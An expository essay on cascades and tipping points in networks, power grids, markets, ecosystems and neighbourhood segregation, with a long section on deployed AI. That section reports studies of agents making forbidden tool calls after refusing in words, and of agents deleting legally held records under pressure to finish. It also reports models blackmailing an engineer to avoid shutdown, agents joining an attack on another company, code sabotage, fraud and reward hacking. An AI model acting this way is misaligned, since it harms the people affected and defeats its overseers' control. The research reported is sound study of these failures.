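In a cascade, failures spread through the connections between members. Duncan Watts's *A Simple Model of Global Cascades on Random Networks* (2002) applied Granovetter's thresholds to a network in which each member responds only to its neighbours. If members fail when at least 18% of their neighbours have failed, one failed neighbour is enough to bring down a member with five neighbours (20%) but not one with six (about 17%). Watts called a member "vulnerable" if a single failed neighbour could bring it down.

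Whether a failure spreads depends on how many new members it exposes. Let pₖ be the share of members with k neighbours, and z the average number of neighbours. Following a random link leads to a member with k neighbours with probability k × pₖ / z. If that member is vulnerable, it fails and exposes its k − 1 other neighbours. Each exposure therefore leads on average to

R = (1/z) × Σ k(k − 1)pₖ

new exposures, where the sum covers only vulnerable members. The failure can spread through a large network if R is greater than 1. For links placed at random and a threshold of 18%, R is about 1.33 when members have five neighbours on average and 0.91 when they have six. It exceeds 1 only when the average is between about 1 and 5.8. With fewer links the network is in pieces, and with more, most members have too many healthy neighbours for one failure to matter.

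Just below the upper limit, nearly all failures die out immediately. But if one takes hold among the vulnerable members, the well-connected members soon have several failed neighbours each, and almost the whole network fails. Such a network can therefore go a long time without a large failure before it collapses.

Ghosh and Shrimali (2025), in *Effect of higher-order interactions on tipping cascades on complex networks*, studied a network of 100 elements that each follow a version of the cubic equation. They pushed one element just past its fold. In random networks with an average of four links per element, it tipped alone if the links were weak, but others followed once link strength passed about 0.12. At that strength, one tipped neighbour supplies only about two thirds of the push an element needs to tip. The rest has to come from neighbours that have shifted a little without tipping.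 Adding interactions among groups of three allowed cascades through even weaker links, although group interactions in the opposite direction suppressed them.

Power grids need a different model, because when a line fails, its load shifts to the others. In a grid of three lines that share a load equally and can carry 100 units each, all three work normally whether each carries 60 units or 70. If one fails when each carries 60, the other two carry 90 each and keep working. If one fails when each carries 70, the other two would have to carry 105 each, so they switch off as well.

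On 14 August 2003 a high-voltage line in Ohio sagged into a tree and switched off, although it was carrying less than half of its rated load. Two neighbouring lines took on more current, sagged and touched trees too. The alarm software in the control room had failed, so the operators did not know about the failures. About an hour after the first one, another important line overloaded and switched off. Within roughly seven minutes, the failures had spread through the north-eastern United States and Ontario and left about 50 million people without power. A joint American and Canadian task force blamed the utility for, among other things, not keeping its trees trimmed, the sort of neglect Rasmussen would expect under pressure to save money.

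A blacked-out grid also shows hysteresis. Many power stations need outside electricity to start up, so repairing the line that failed first does not restore power. Engineers have to restart the grid piece by piece, and in 2003 some areas waited days for power. The grid then worked much as before, so the blackout was a lasting change only on a timescale of hours or days.

Links between banks can absorb small losses but spread large ones. Suppose ten banks each have 10 units of capital, and one of them loses 60. Its capital covers 10, and its creditors lose the other 50. If all nine other banks have lent to it equally, each loses 5.6 and survives. If the banks instead form two separate groups of five, the four creditors in its group lose 12.5 each and fail. If the first loss is 130, the creditors lose 120. In the fully linked network, each of the nine loses 13.3, and all ten banks fail. With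 two groups, only five fail. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) proved a general version of this result in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*. A regulator who had seen the fully linked network absorb many small losses could reasonably but wrongly conclude that it would also absorb a large one.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Prices connect traders even if they have never lent to one another. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, worries about Greek debt were already pushing down American share prices. At 2:32, according to the joint report of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a mutual fund started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

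High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. These programs avoid holding much for long, so they soon sold again, often to one another. That raised the volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster. As prices dropped, other automated traders reached their risk limits and withdrew, so fewer bids remained and each further sale moved the price more. In a 14-second span after 2:45, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

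At 2:45:28 the exchange's system paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers came back and the price began to rise. Individual shares kept falling for a few minutes, some to a cent, because many firms that normally quote prices had stopped doing so. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%. Most prices were back near their earlier level by 3:00, and the index closed about 3% down.

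The fund's share of the blame is still disputed. The exchange pointed out that the fund's program kept selling while prices recovered, so its selling could not have caused the crash unless buyers had also withdrawn. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) found that high-frequency traders made the fall worse by trading in their usual way, but did not start it. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, later pleaded guilty to placing large fake sell orders, including some on the day of the crash.

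Whoever started it, the crash had reinforcing feedback and an effect far out of proportion to its trigger, but it was easily reversible. Once the feedback stopped, prices returned within half an hour without anyone having to push them back, so this was not a lasting regime change.

### The outages of November 2026

Knight's servers and the flash crash left detailed records of cause and effect. It is much harder to judge whether separate failures are related when at first they share only their timing. Between 12 and 17 November 2026, Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had serious outages. The Los Angeles Times (2026) reported in *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages.

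A technology executive quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) called pure coincidence "statistically improbable" and suspected a shared vendor, update or dependency. Herbert Lin of Stanford thought a common agent was very unlikely but said nobody could rule it out.

The claim about probability can be checked against the usual rate of outages. *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) reports figures from Downdetector, a site that collects user complaints. The site normally records a little over one large American outage a week, but it recorded four that week. If outages occurred independently at a steady rate of 1.2 a week, about 3% of weeks would have four or more, which is nearly two weeks a year. Two other weeks in the past year had more than four, one of them at Christmas. Outages may therefore cluster more than this simple model predicts, perhaps because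 heavy use strains many systems at once. The count for the previous 30 days was typical, and large outages had become rarer since about 2022.

A different count makes the week look more unusual. TechRadar's *'Plan for more disruption, not less'* (2026) reports that the researcher Rohit Krishnan found it was probably the worst run of outages since August 2013. But people made these counts because the week was striking, and even a run that chance produces only once in 13 years has to happen in some week. Neither count is evidence about what caused the outages.

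The FAA's failure is the best documented. Its contractor, L3Harris, was replacing routers at remote sites, and The Korea Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding* (2026) notes that the old ones had been due for replacement in 2006. L3Harris changed a router in Amarillo, Texas, and for three weeks nothing seemed wrong. On 13 November it installed another in El Dorado, Arkansas. The network then received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, old equipment became unstable, and 17 of the 22 centres that control flights between airports lost reliable radio and radar. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* quotes the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, as saying that contractors had done such work "thousands of times" without these problems. As at Flixborough, past success was a poor guide to how the system would behave under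 a new combination of conditions.

None of this has an obvious connection with a faulty update at Apple or a software bug at JPMorgan Chase. The most plausible link is indirect. Senator Mark Warner argued that AI now finds software flaws so quickly that organisations have to patch many systems at once, and that hurried patches break things. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed the NSA's outage to patching. Microsoft traced part of its failure to a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, but had not disclosed what the fix was for, according to the Los Angeles Times. The FAA, by contrast, was replacing old hardware and copper lines.

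If patching pressure has made outages more common, the number should stay high for months, and one week of data cannot show that. Even then, the November outages would not form a cascade in the sense used here, because under a shared pressure each organisation would have failed even if the others had not. Fang and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether a cascade requires one event to cause the next, and some use the word for things that merely tip together.

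The official denials were not very strong evidence either, since they came within days. The cause of the FAA's failure became public only on 1 December, when L3Harris explained that incompatible routers had flooded the network with messages, according to Scripps News' *Contractor reveals what triggered nationwide FAA ground stop* (2026). Coincidence is still the best explanation of the timing, though patching may have contributed to one or two of the outages.

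### The drifting systems that never failed

Thiokol's engineers had a similar problem with data on the night before the *Challenger* launch. They looked only at the flights with damaged O-rings and found damage in both warm and cool weather, with no clear pattern. The presidential commission later included the flights without damage and found that damage had occurred on all four flights with ring temperatures of 17°C or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones.

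Studying only disasters leaves out the comparison with plants that stayed safe. Suppose investigators find drift in nine out of ten of the accidents they examine. This would link drift to accidents if only one in ten safe plants had drifted as far, but not if nine in ten had. Investigators rarely know which is true, because they don't normally examine plants that haven't had an accident. Rasmussen observed that workers almost never follow rules to the letter, so after any accident it is easy to find someone who broke one. A broken rule is therefore weak evidence of what caused the accident. The same caution applies to his claim that the accident was waiting to happen, because an investigator can't replay events at the ferry company without the fatal slip to see whether another would have followed.

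Knowing the outcome also distorts judgement. In experiments by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975), people who were told how a historical episode ended rated that ending as more likely than people who weren't told did. The two groups also thought different facts were important. Although Vaughan chose her case because the shuttle was lost, she tried to avoid this bias by working from documents written before the launch. She found that many of the supposedly obvious warnings had looked weak or mixed when they arrived.

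Aviation has some of the missing data on how often people break procedure without an accident. In *On Error Management* (2000), Robert Helmreich reported on errors that observers in the cockpit recorded during ordinary airline flights. More than half were deliberate departures from procedure, and only about 2% of those had any consequence. Like *Challenger*'s engineers and the ferry's managers, these crews departed from procedure, but they nearly always landed safely. The departures were still risky, since a rare consequence can be a crash. But counting broken rules would single out many crews who were in no unusual danger, and industries without such observers don't have even that count.

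## AI systems in use when their surroundings change

When a pilot departs from procedure, an observer can record it. An AI program can make more mistakes without any such departure, because it applies the same rule to cases that have changed. Researchers call this distribution shift, meaning that the data a program processes in use differ from the data it learned from.

### How an unchanged program makes more errors

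Suppose the imaginary hospital has a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program has learned only to flag every patient with a fever. In an ordinary month, 100 of 1,000 patients have a fever. Sepsis develops in 80 of them and in 18 (2%) of the other 900. The program therefore raises 20 false alarms and misses 18 cases, so it is wrong about 3.8% of patients.

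| Month | Patients with fever | Share of them with sepsis | False alarms | Missed cases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 80% | 20 | 18 | 3.8% |
| Neighbouring hospital sends its infectious patients | 300 | 80% | 60 | 14 | 7.4% |
| A virus now causes most fevers | 100 | 30% | 70 | 18 | 8.8% |

Extra patients from the neighbouring hospital change the inputs, but a fever still means what it did before. The virus changes what a fever means while the inputs look the same. Staff who track the number of fevers would notice the extra patients immediately, but they would miss the effect of the virus until someone compared the alarms with the final diagnoses.

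The remedies differ too. Retraining the program on the transferred patients would not improve its rule, because four in five patients with a fever still develop sepsis. With the virus, a program that flagged nobody would make 48 errors instead of 88, but all 48 would be missed cases, which are much worse than false alarms.

A program can also change the outcomes it predicts, which researchers call performative prediction. Suppose doctors respond to every alarm in an ordinary month with early antibiotics, which prevent half of the 80 sepsis cases. The records then show 60 false alarms instead of 20. If engineers retrain the program on those records, it will estimate that a patient with a fever has a 40% risk of sepsis. If it flags only patients whose risk is above 50%, it will stop warning about fevers, doctors will stop giving those patients early antibiotics, and the cases will return.

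*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) lists several kinds of real change. A hospital that buys rural practices starts to see different patients. Statins made older predictions of heart disease inaccurate. A program for reading mammograms made some radiologists worse at spotting disease because they relied on it too much.

### The sepsis alert that Michigan switched off

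Finlayson and colleagues' main example is a widely used sepsis alert from the software company Epic Systems. In April 2020, three to four weeks after the University of Michigan's hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, nurses were reporting too many alerts, and the hospital's committee for clinical AI turned the alert off. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired that committee, explain that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

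In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the program flagged 953 of 10,159 patients a day, or 9%. Three weeks after, it flagged 1,363 of 6,634, or 21%.

Part of that rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so they had fewer patients and many of the healthier ones were absent. If none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, the share would have risen to about 14% with no additional alerts. The rest of the rise reflects about 400 additional alerts a day.

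Wong and colleagues did not check whether those alerts were right. Patients in the first wave were unusually ill, so some of the extra warnings may have been correct. The counts show that nurses received more alerts while caring for fewer patients, but not how much less accurate the program had become. This was not a tipping point, because one alert did not cause the next and the committee could end the problem by switching the alerts off. The problem was also easier to notice because nurses could complain about the extra alerts, which they could not have done if the pandemic had made the program miss cases instead.

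Slower changes in patients and treatment can also make a program less accurate. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model, trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010, on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than in the earlier period.

It is hard to predict which changes will matter. Finlayson and colleagues had warned that a more sensitive blood test for heart damage could cause problems. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* found no shift in the data at two hospitals that had adopted the test. At another hospital, a change in how often doctors ordered two other blood tests caused a shift.

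### Models that hold steady and then fail

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) studied how the accuracy of models changes over time when there is no abrupt change in the data. They used 32 datasets on hospital waiting times, flight delays, share prices and weather, excluding any in which the quantity to be predicted changed abruptly. They trained four common types of model on each dataset and simulated 20,000 deployments for each of the 128 combinations. In each simulation, they trained the model on one year of data and tested it on data from a randomly chosen later date. They then divided the later error by the error at the time of training.

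Accuracy declined with age in 91% of the combinations. The declines ranged from mild to severe, and many models got worse only gradually. Others stayed accurate for a long time and then failed abruptly. One neural network predicted well for about a year before its errors rose sharply, while a simpler linear model stayed accurate on the same data. In some models the typical error hardly rose but the worst errors grew, so an average would have hidden the problem.

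A fixed rule can fail suddenly under slow drift. Suppose a model is trained on data from a year when a clinic never had more than 30 people waiting. As attendance slowly rises, the model predicts well until the queue regularly passes 30, after which it has to extrapolate beyond its training data. A linear model extrapolates in a straight line, which may still be roughly right, whereas a neural network's output can be almost anything. This may be why the two models degraded differently, though Vela and colleagues left the cause for later research.

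They concluded that the models were more at fault than the data. The linear model's success supports this, because it shows the records still contained a usable pattern. But checking the predicted quantity for jumps would not reveal a change in what the inputs mean, so the data may have been more at fault than this conclusion suggests.

Abrupt failure of this kind resembles tipping but lacks its mechanism, because an unchanged model's errors do not by themselves cause more errors. Training a new model can also usually reverse the failure, since newly trained models in the study started out accurate whatever the date. Reinforcing feedback would have to come from the people around the model, for example if bad predictions led staff to stop recording the data it needs.

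### When a language model gets tools

Those programs each predict one quantity, but a large language model has to behave well across requests that nobody can list in advance. Developers do most of its safety training and testing on text. Its surroundings change when a company connects it to software tools that let it open a patient's file or send money, as well as write about doing so.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested whether refusals in chat carry over to actions. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched sets that posed the same request with and without tools. They used fixed rules to classify tool calls as unsafe, for instance if a call requested protected data. Once models had tools, they made unsafe calls for some of the harmful requests they had refused in chat. The share of these requests that led to an unsafe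 call ranged from 10% for Cohere's Command R 7B to 52% for Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, with three other open models in between.

Command R did well largely because it seldom used tools. It called tools in response to only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The prompts with tools also named the tools to use, so they differed from the prompts without tools in more than whether tools were available.

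Gupta and colleagues also examined a pattern of activity inside the models that is associated with refusal. The pattern was weaker in four of the five models when tools were present, and a weaker pattern predicted unsafe tool calls in all five. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented only some of those calls, mostly by stopping the model from using tools. The weakened pattern is therefore at most part of the explanation.

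Larger models had a similar problem in *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, February 2026), which tested six models in 17,420 trials, most of which were attempts to obtain forbidden data or actions. Under ordinary instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of those attempts, while the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. Claude did better mainly by not using the tools. The scoring was strict, because in four of the six subject areas any call to a tool that opened sensitive data counted as forbidden.

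The comparison between instructions is more informative because the scoring stayed the same. A reminder to check that each action was authorised raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 31% to 73%. Encouragement to use all available tools lowered it to 16%. A customer's engineer might add that encouragement to make a product more helpful. Even with the safety reminder, the six models refused in words but made the forbidden tool call anyway in a total of 219 trials.

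*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that much alignment research assumes, without testing it, that a model that behaves well in chat will also behave well as an agent. It cites an experiment in which standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat but not when it acted as an agent. It concedes that nobody knows how large the gap between chat and agent behaviour usually is.

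### Longer tasks

A long task is riskier than a short one even if the model behaves the same way throughout. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, begins with the textbook calculation. If each step independently goes wrong with probability ε, the chance of completing n steps without error is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which declines smoothly as n grows, without any feedback. With a 1% error rate, an agent completes 10 steps correctly 90% of the time and 100 steps only 37% of the time.

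The survey distinguishes these accumulating errors from goal drift, in which each step may be competent but the agent has begun to pursue a different aim. One cause is that agents summarise their earlier work to save space. A summary that keeps only what seems useful for the task can drop a safety rule that has not come up yet.

The amount of text in a model's input can also change its behaviour. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) gave agents harmful requests along with up to 200,000 tokens (word fragments) of other material. With more text, GPT-4.1 nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while xAI's Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10%. Testing with only short prompts would not have revealed either change.

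Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, put models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They told the models to maximise profit, while stakeholders sent messages pressing them to favour the environment instead. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o mini drifted from its goal, but every newer model tested kept to it almost perfectly.

Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted. Qwen3 235B and the standard version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, although they had resisted the same pressure when they started fresh. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned reliably to the original goal.

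That resembles hysteresis, because the same instructions led to different behaviour depending on what had happened before. But the models had only ten steps to recover, and all of them inherited the same drifting run. In a second simulation, set in an emergency department, most recovered well. The agent there was told to put insured patients first and was pressured to treat the sickest first, so "drift" in these tests means disobeying the operator, which isn't necessarily harmful.

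Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, give a reason to doubt that drift keeps growing. At each turn of a conversation they measured the gap D between a model's word predictions and those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference. In three open models the gap levelled off, and reminders of the goal lowered it. They summarised this by fitting a line to the change in the gap from one turn to the next:

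ΔD = a + bD

If b is negative, a large gap tends to shrink, and the gap settles at −a/b. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, that level was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with them.

This is what balancing feedback would produce, and it counts against the idea that every long conversation ends in runaway drift. But it can't rule out a tipping point. A straight line crosses zero only once, so the method would find a single resting level even in a system with two. The conversations were also short, with only eight turns in one of the two tasks.

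### Pressure to finish and users who stop checking

An agent's surroundings include the person supervising it. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave four models tasks that the models could finish only by breaking a written rule. In one task, the agent had to shrink a store of records below a size limit. It could not do so without deleting records under a legal hold, an order to preserve them. The safe choice was to stop and report the problem.

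Without extra pressure, the agents broke the rule in 29% of runs. Lee and colleagues then added a line telling the agent not to stop until the job was done, and repeated the message up to six times if it tried to stop. The violation rate rose to 58% overall, and from zero to 27% for the only commercial model tested.

Under that pressure, the user's behavior also affected how often the three open models broke the rule. They did so in 65% of runs when a scripted user expressed trust and told the agent to carry on, and in 42% when the user asked the agent to justify each action before continuing. With no user present, asking the agent to keep written notes of its reasons also reduced violations, but by less, and one model kept the notes and broke the rule just as often.

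Real users may be moving in the riskier direction. Lee and colleagues cite Anthropic figures in which new users let an agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%. If users check less because nothing has gone wrong, and see fewer problems because they check less, that is the kind of drift Rasmussen described. The experiment did not test for this feedback loop, and its users followed scripts.

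OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that existing tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of whole tasks before restoring limited access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had meant to isolate the roughly 1,200 agents that coordinated in July 2026, but about 700 of them joined an attack on another company.

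### Whether good behaviour carries over

Developers can train a model to pass a test that it used to fail, but the improvement may not extend to other situations. In fictional dilemmas, some of Anthropic's earlier models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of trials. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in that test. It also reports that training directly on scenarios like those in the test can suppress the behaviour in the test without generalising well.

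Passing one test also does not rule out other failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

The best evidence that good behaviour can spread comes from OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). In one stage of training, the researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. This model did better on 44 of 53 separately built tests, and significantly worse on three, than a model that had the same amount of training without those conversations. The average improvement across all 53 tests was 9 percentage points.

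In a stricter version, the added conversations were all about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests on other subjects. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. This is strong evidence that training can teach more than the cases it covers. It is weaker evidence that the model would be safe in a new setting, because 0.40 is still a low score. Scores on different alignment tests were also only weakly correlated across OpenAI's models, at about 0.11 on average, so a model's score on one test is a poor predictor of its score on another.

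### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Distribution shift changes a model's surroundings but not the model itself. In 2025, Betley and colleagues changed the model instead. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they further trained a language model on computer code with security flaws, and it began to misbehave on tasks unrelated to code. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite that work together with Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring to earn reward without doing the task as intended. They summarise the findings as narrow misbehaviour spreading to harmful advice, deception and sabotage of safety research.

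Reward hacking does not always spread to broader misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined versions of two OpenAI models that had learned to reward hack, and both scored 0% on its main test of misalignment. But one showed more activity in an internal feature linked to a "toxic persona", so the training had caused a change that the test did not detect.

Researchers still disagree about why narrow training can have such broad effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the explanations are hard to compare because they are based on different models and training data. The resulting behaviour also varies with the training data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice give harmful recommendations.

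This evidence is relevant to environment shift only indirectly, through the way people respond to the shift. When an epidemic makes a hospital's program inaccurate, the obvious remedy is to retrain it on data from the new patients. If the program is a language model, that narrow correction could also change how it handles discharge letters or confidential records, and a test on epidemic patients alone would not reveal this. The evidence does not show that an unchanged model will start behaving badly when its surroundings change. It also does not establish a tipping point, since an effect can be out of proportion to its cause without involving feedback or being hard to reverse.

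## How common tipping points are in large datasets

The Regime Shifts Database is probably the largest catalogue of regime changes in nature, but it can't show how often systems tip because it leaves out the lakes and reefs that stayed as they were. According to Rocha and colleagues, it covers over 30 types of regime change and more than 3,500 cases, and its compilers include only those with a proposed feedback mechanism. To find out how common tipping is, researchers have to start with cases chosen for reasons other than tipping and count the ones that tipped.

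### Thousands of measurements in the field

In 2020 the ecologist Helmut Hillebrand and co-authors pooled 4,601 measurements from field experiments and observations of how ecosystems respond to pressures such as warming, fertiliser and fishing. A typical measurement compares a disturbed site with an undisturbed one, for example by weighing the plants on fertilised and unfertilised grassland. The original studies were not designed to find thresholds, so the dataset is less likely to over-represent them.

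Hillebrand's group sorted the measurements into 36 datasets and ran three tests on each:

| What they looked for | Datasets in which they found it |
|---|---|
| Responses that change as pressure rises | 23 of 36 |
| Responses whose spread changes as pressure rises | 8 of 36 |
| Responses that fall into separate clusters | 0 of 36 |

The test of spread works because, near a threshold, some sites will have tipped and others won't have. But in three of the eight datasets the spread changed only at the highest pressures, and in two it shrank. The other three fit a threshold: the effects of land use on mammals, of warming on corals and of fertiliser on soil microbes. The test for clusters matches the idea of two regimes most closely, and no dataset came near to passing it.

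Ecosystems mostly responded more strongly as pressure increased, but the responses varied widely. Even the weakest pressures sometimes changed a process more than fivefold. Hillebrand and co-authors therefore warned that belief in thresholds leads people to underestimate the effects of small pressures, and doubted that anyone could work out safe limits from such data.

### What noise and short studies can hide

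These tests can miss a real threshold. Suppose clear ponds hold 100 kg of plants on average and cloudy ones hold 50 kg. If ponds of each kind vary around their average with a standard deviation of 10 kg, a histogram of equal numbers of each will have two obvious humps. With a standard deviation of 25 kg or more, the humps merge into one, although every pond is still in one regime or the other. Averaging across ponds can also hide thresholds. If each pond tips at a different level of pollution and these levels are evenly spaced, the average weight of plants falls in a straight line as pollution rises, even though no single pond changes gradually.

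Hillebrand's group found much the same in simulations. Their tests could detect thresholds in clean artificial data, but moderate noise made the test for clusters useless. Four resilience researchers replied in the same journal that pooling data can hide thresholds that studies of single ecosystems have documented. They added that managers can use a threshold without knowing exactly where it is. In experiments on sharing a resource, people who knew that a threshold existed avoided it.

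The studies were also short, rarely lasting more than tens of generations of the organisms studied. *Special feature*, an introduction to research on long ecological records, points out that lake and bog sediments contain repeated reorganisations of ecosystems. Hillebrand and co-authors had anticipated the objection that short studies miss thresholds. They argued that if ecologists can always blame a missing threshold on a short record, no data will ever count against thresholds. Their argument is fair, and sediments only partly answer it, because an ecosystem that reorganises when the climate changes may be responding to the climate without any feedback of its own.

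Even shallow lakes, the standard example of tipping points, are a less clear-cut case than they once seemed. Rocha and colleagues report that many lakes in large datasets don't fit the theory of two stable states, and Krueger and colleagues cite work in which algae increased in proportion to nutrients over several years. But the datasets are only a partial test of the theory, which is about the amount of nutrients flowing into a lake. They usually record the concentration in the water, which the lake's own plants and sediment affect.

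Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Disturbance theory for ecosystem ecologists* calls threshold responses common, but it uses the term whenever an ecosystem absorbs a lot of damage before its functioning declines. A forest that keeps growing at its usual rate until insects have killed a third of the trees would qualify, even if it has only one regime. *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science* also attributes the disagreement to differences in scale, systems studied and method.

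Hillebrand's result is good evidence that managers can't use pooled data to locate a threshold, but much weaker evidence about how many individual ecosystems have one.

### Looking for the jump in American cities

American neighbourhoods are easier to compare than ecosystems because the census measures them all in the same way. *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation* (Card, Mas and Rothstein, 2008) tested Schelling's idea that white residents leave a neighbourhood once its minority share passes some level. It used data from 1970 to 2000 on census tracts, areas of about 4,000 people, in more than 100 metropolitan areas.

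They assumed that each city has its own tipping point in each decade. In simplified form, their equation is

Δw = p(m − m\*) + d × J + other factors

The variable m is a tract's minority share at the start of the decade, and m\* is the city's tipping point. Δw is the change in the number of white residents over that decade, as a percentage of the tract's initial population. The function p is smooth, and J is 1 if m is above m\* and 0 otherwise. The coefficient d should be zero if tracts change smoothly, and large and negative if they tip.

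The tipping point, m\*, isn't known in advance, so Card and colleagues estimated it in two ways. They tried every minority share up to 50% and kept the one at which a single step best fitted the data. They also looked for the share at which a tract's white population grew at the city's average rate, since it should grow faster than average in tracts below the tipping point and more slowly in those above it.

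Anyone who searches a noisy dataset for its biggest jump will find one, even if there is no tipping. So they used a random two thirds of the tracts to locate m\* and measured d only on the other third.

| Decade | Average tipping point (best step) | Average tipping point (city average) | Drop in white growth at the tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 9% | 12% | 12 points |
| 1980s | 12% | 14% | 14 points |
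| 1990s | 14% | 14% | 7 points |

The drops in the last column use the second method. Most cities' tipping points were between 5% and 20%, and they were higher where white residents held more tolerant attitudes, as the theory predicts. Some cities were exceptions, such as Pittsburgh in the 1980s, where white population growth changed smoothly with the minority share.

One result fitted Schelling's account less well. The minority population hardly jumped where the white population dropped, although it should have if minority families were taking over the homes that white families left. Total population growth fell there, and so did the building of new homes.

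### What the jumps were made of

*Empirics of Strategic Interdependence* (Easterly, 2009) used the same census data and found almost no tipping. Easterly fitted one curve to the change in white share between 1970 and 2000 across about 41,000 tracts. Mostly white neighbourhoods lost white share whatever their initial level, and they lost more than mixed neighbourhoods did. Even when Easterly let the height of the curve differ between 202 metropolitan areas, only Johnson City, Tennessee, had a tipping point.

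The two papers tested for different kinds of tipping point. Easterly's is a border between two basins, like the count of 28 patients on the imaginary ward, so a neighbourhood on the whiter side should become whiter still. For Card and colleagues, it is the fold at which the mixed regime disappears, like the 24 patients the ward holds when arrivals reach six a day, so neighbourhoods just below that point can stay mixed. A near tripling of the nonwhite population also complicated Easterly's test, because it lowered the white share almost everywhere and could have hidden a border. Card and colleagues largely avoided this problem by comparing each tract with its own city.

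Davis, Easton and Thies (2025) raised a more damaging criticism in *Segregation, Spillovers, and the Locus of Racial Change*. They mapped the tracts behind the jump in Chicago, one of the most striking. Between 1970 and 1980, white growth there dropped by about 30 points once the minority share passed 5.7%. Many of the tracts below that level were suburbs that white families were moving into. The drop therefore combined white families' arrival in the suburbs with their departure from the city, and Schelling's model describes only the departure.

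Davis and colleagues then divided the tracts in all the cities by location. In the suburbs, the jumps were large during the first two decades, but they came from white families choosing new homes away from minority areas. In city tracts far from existing minority areas, where a tract's own minority share should matter most, they found no measurable jump in the first two decades and a small one in the third. In city tracts close to minority areas, the jump averaged about 5 points, less than half the overall jump that Card and colleagues had found.

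The size of the estimate still depends on how researchers treat fast-growing suburbs. In a 2024 draft, Davis and colleagues estimated the jumps at zero after leaving out tracts whose population grew by more than 60% in a decade.

Even so, the white share fell by at least 50 percentage points in 30 years in 3,965 of the tracts Easterly studied, or nearly 10%. Davis and colleagues found that such drastic change was concentrated along the edges of existing minority areas. Schelling's checkerboard model predicts this pattern because its households respond to nearby blocks as well as to their own. Change that spreads outward from an edge can involve strong feedback even if there is no fixed percentage at which a tract tips.

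*Distinguishing Causes of Neighborhood Racial Change* (Bayer, Casey and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence for part of that feedback. It compares homeowners who got a neighbour of a different race right next door with those who got one a few doors away. Both Black and white homeowners were more likely to move when the neighbour was right next door. This shows that individuals react to one another, but the reaction could be too weak to tip a whole neighbourhood.

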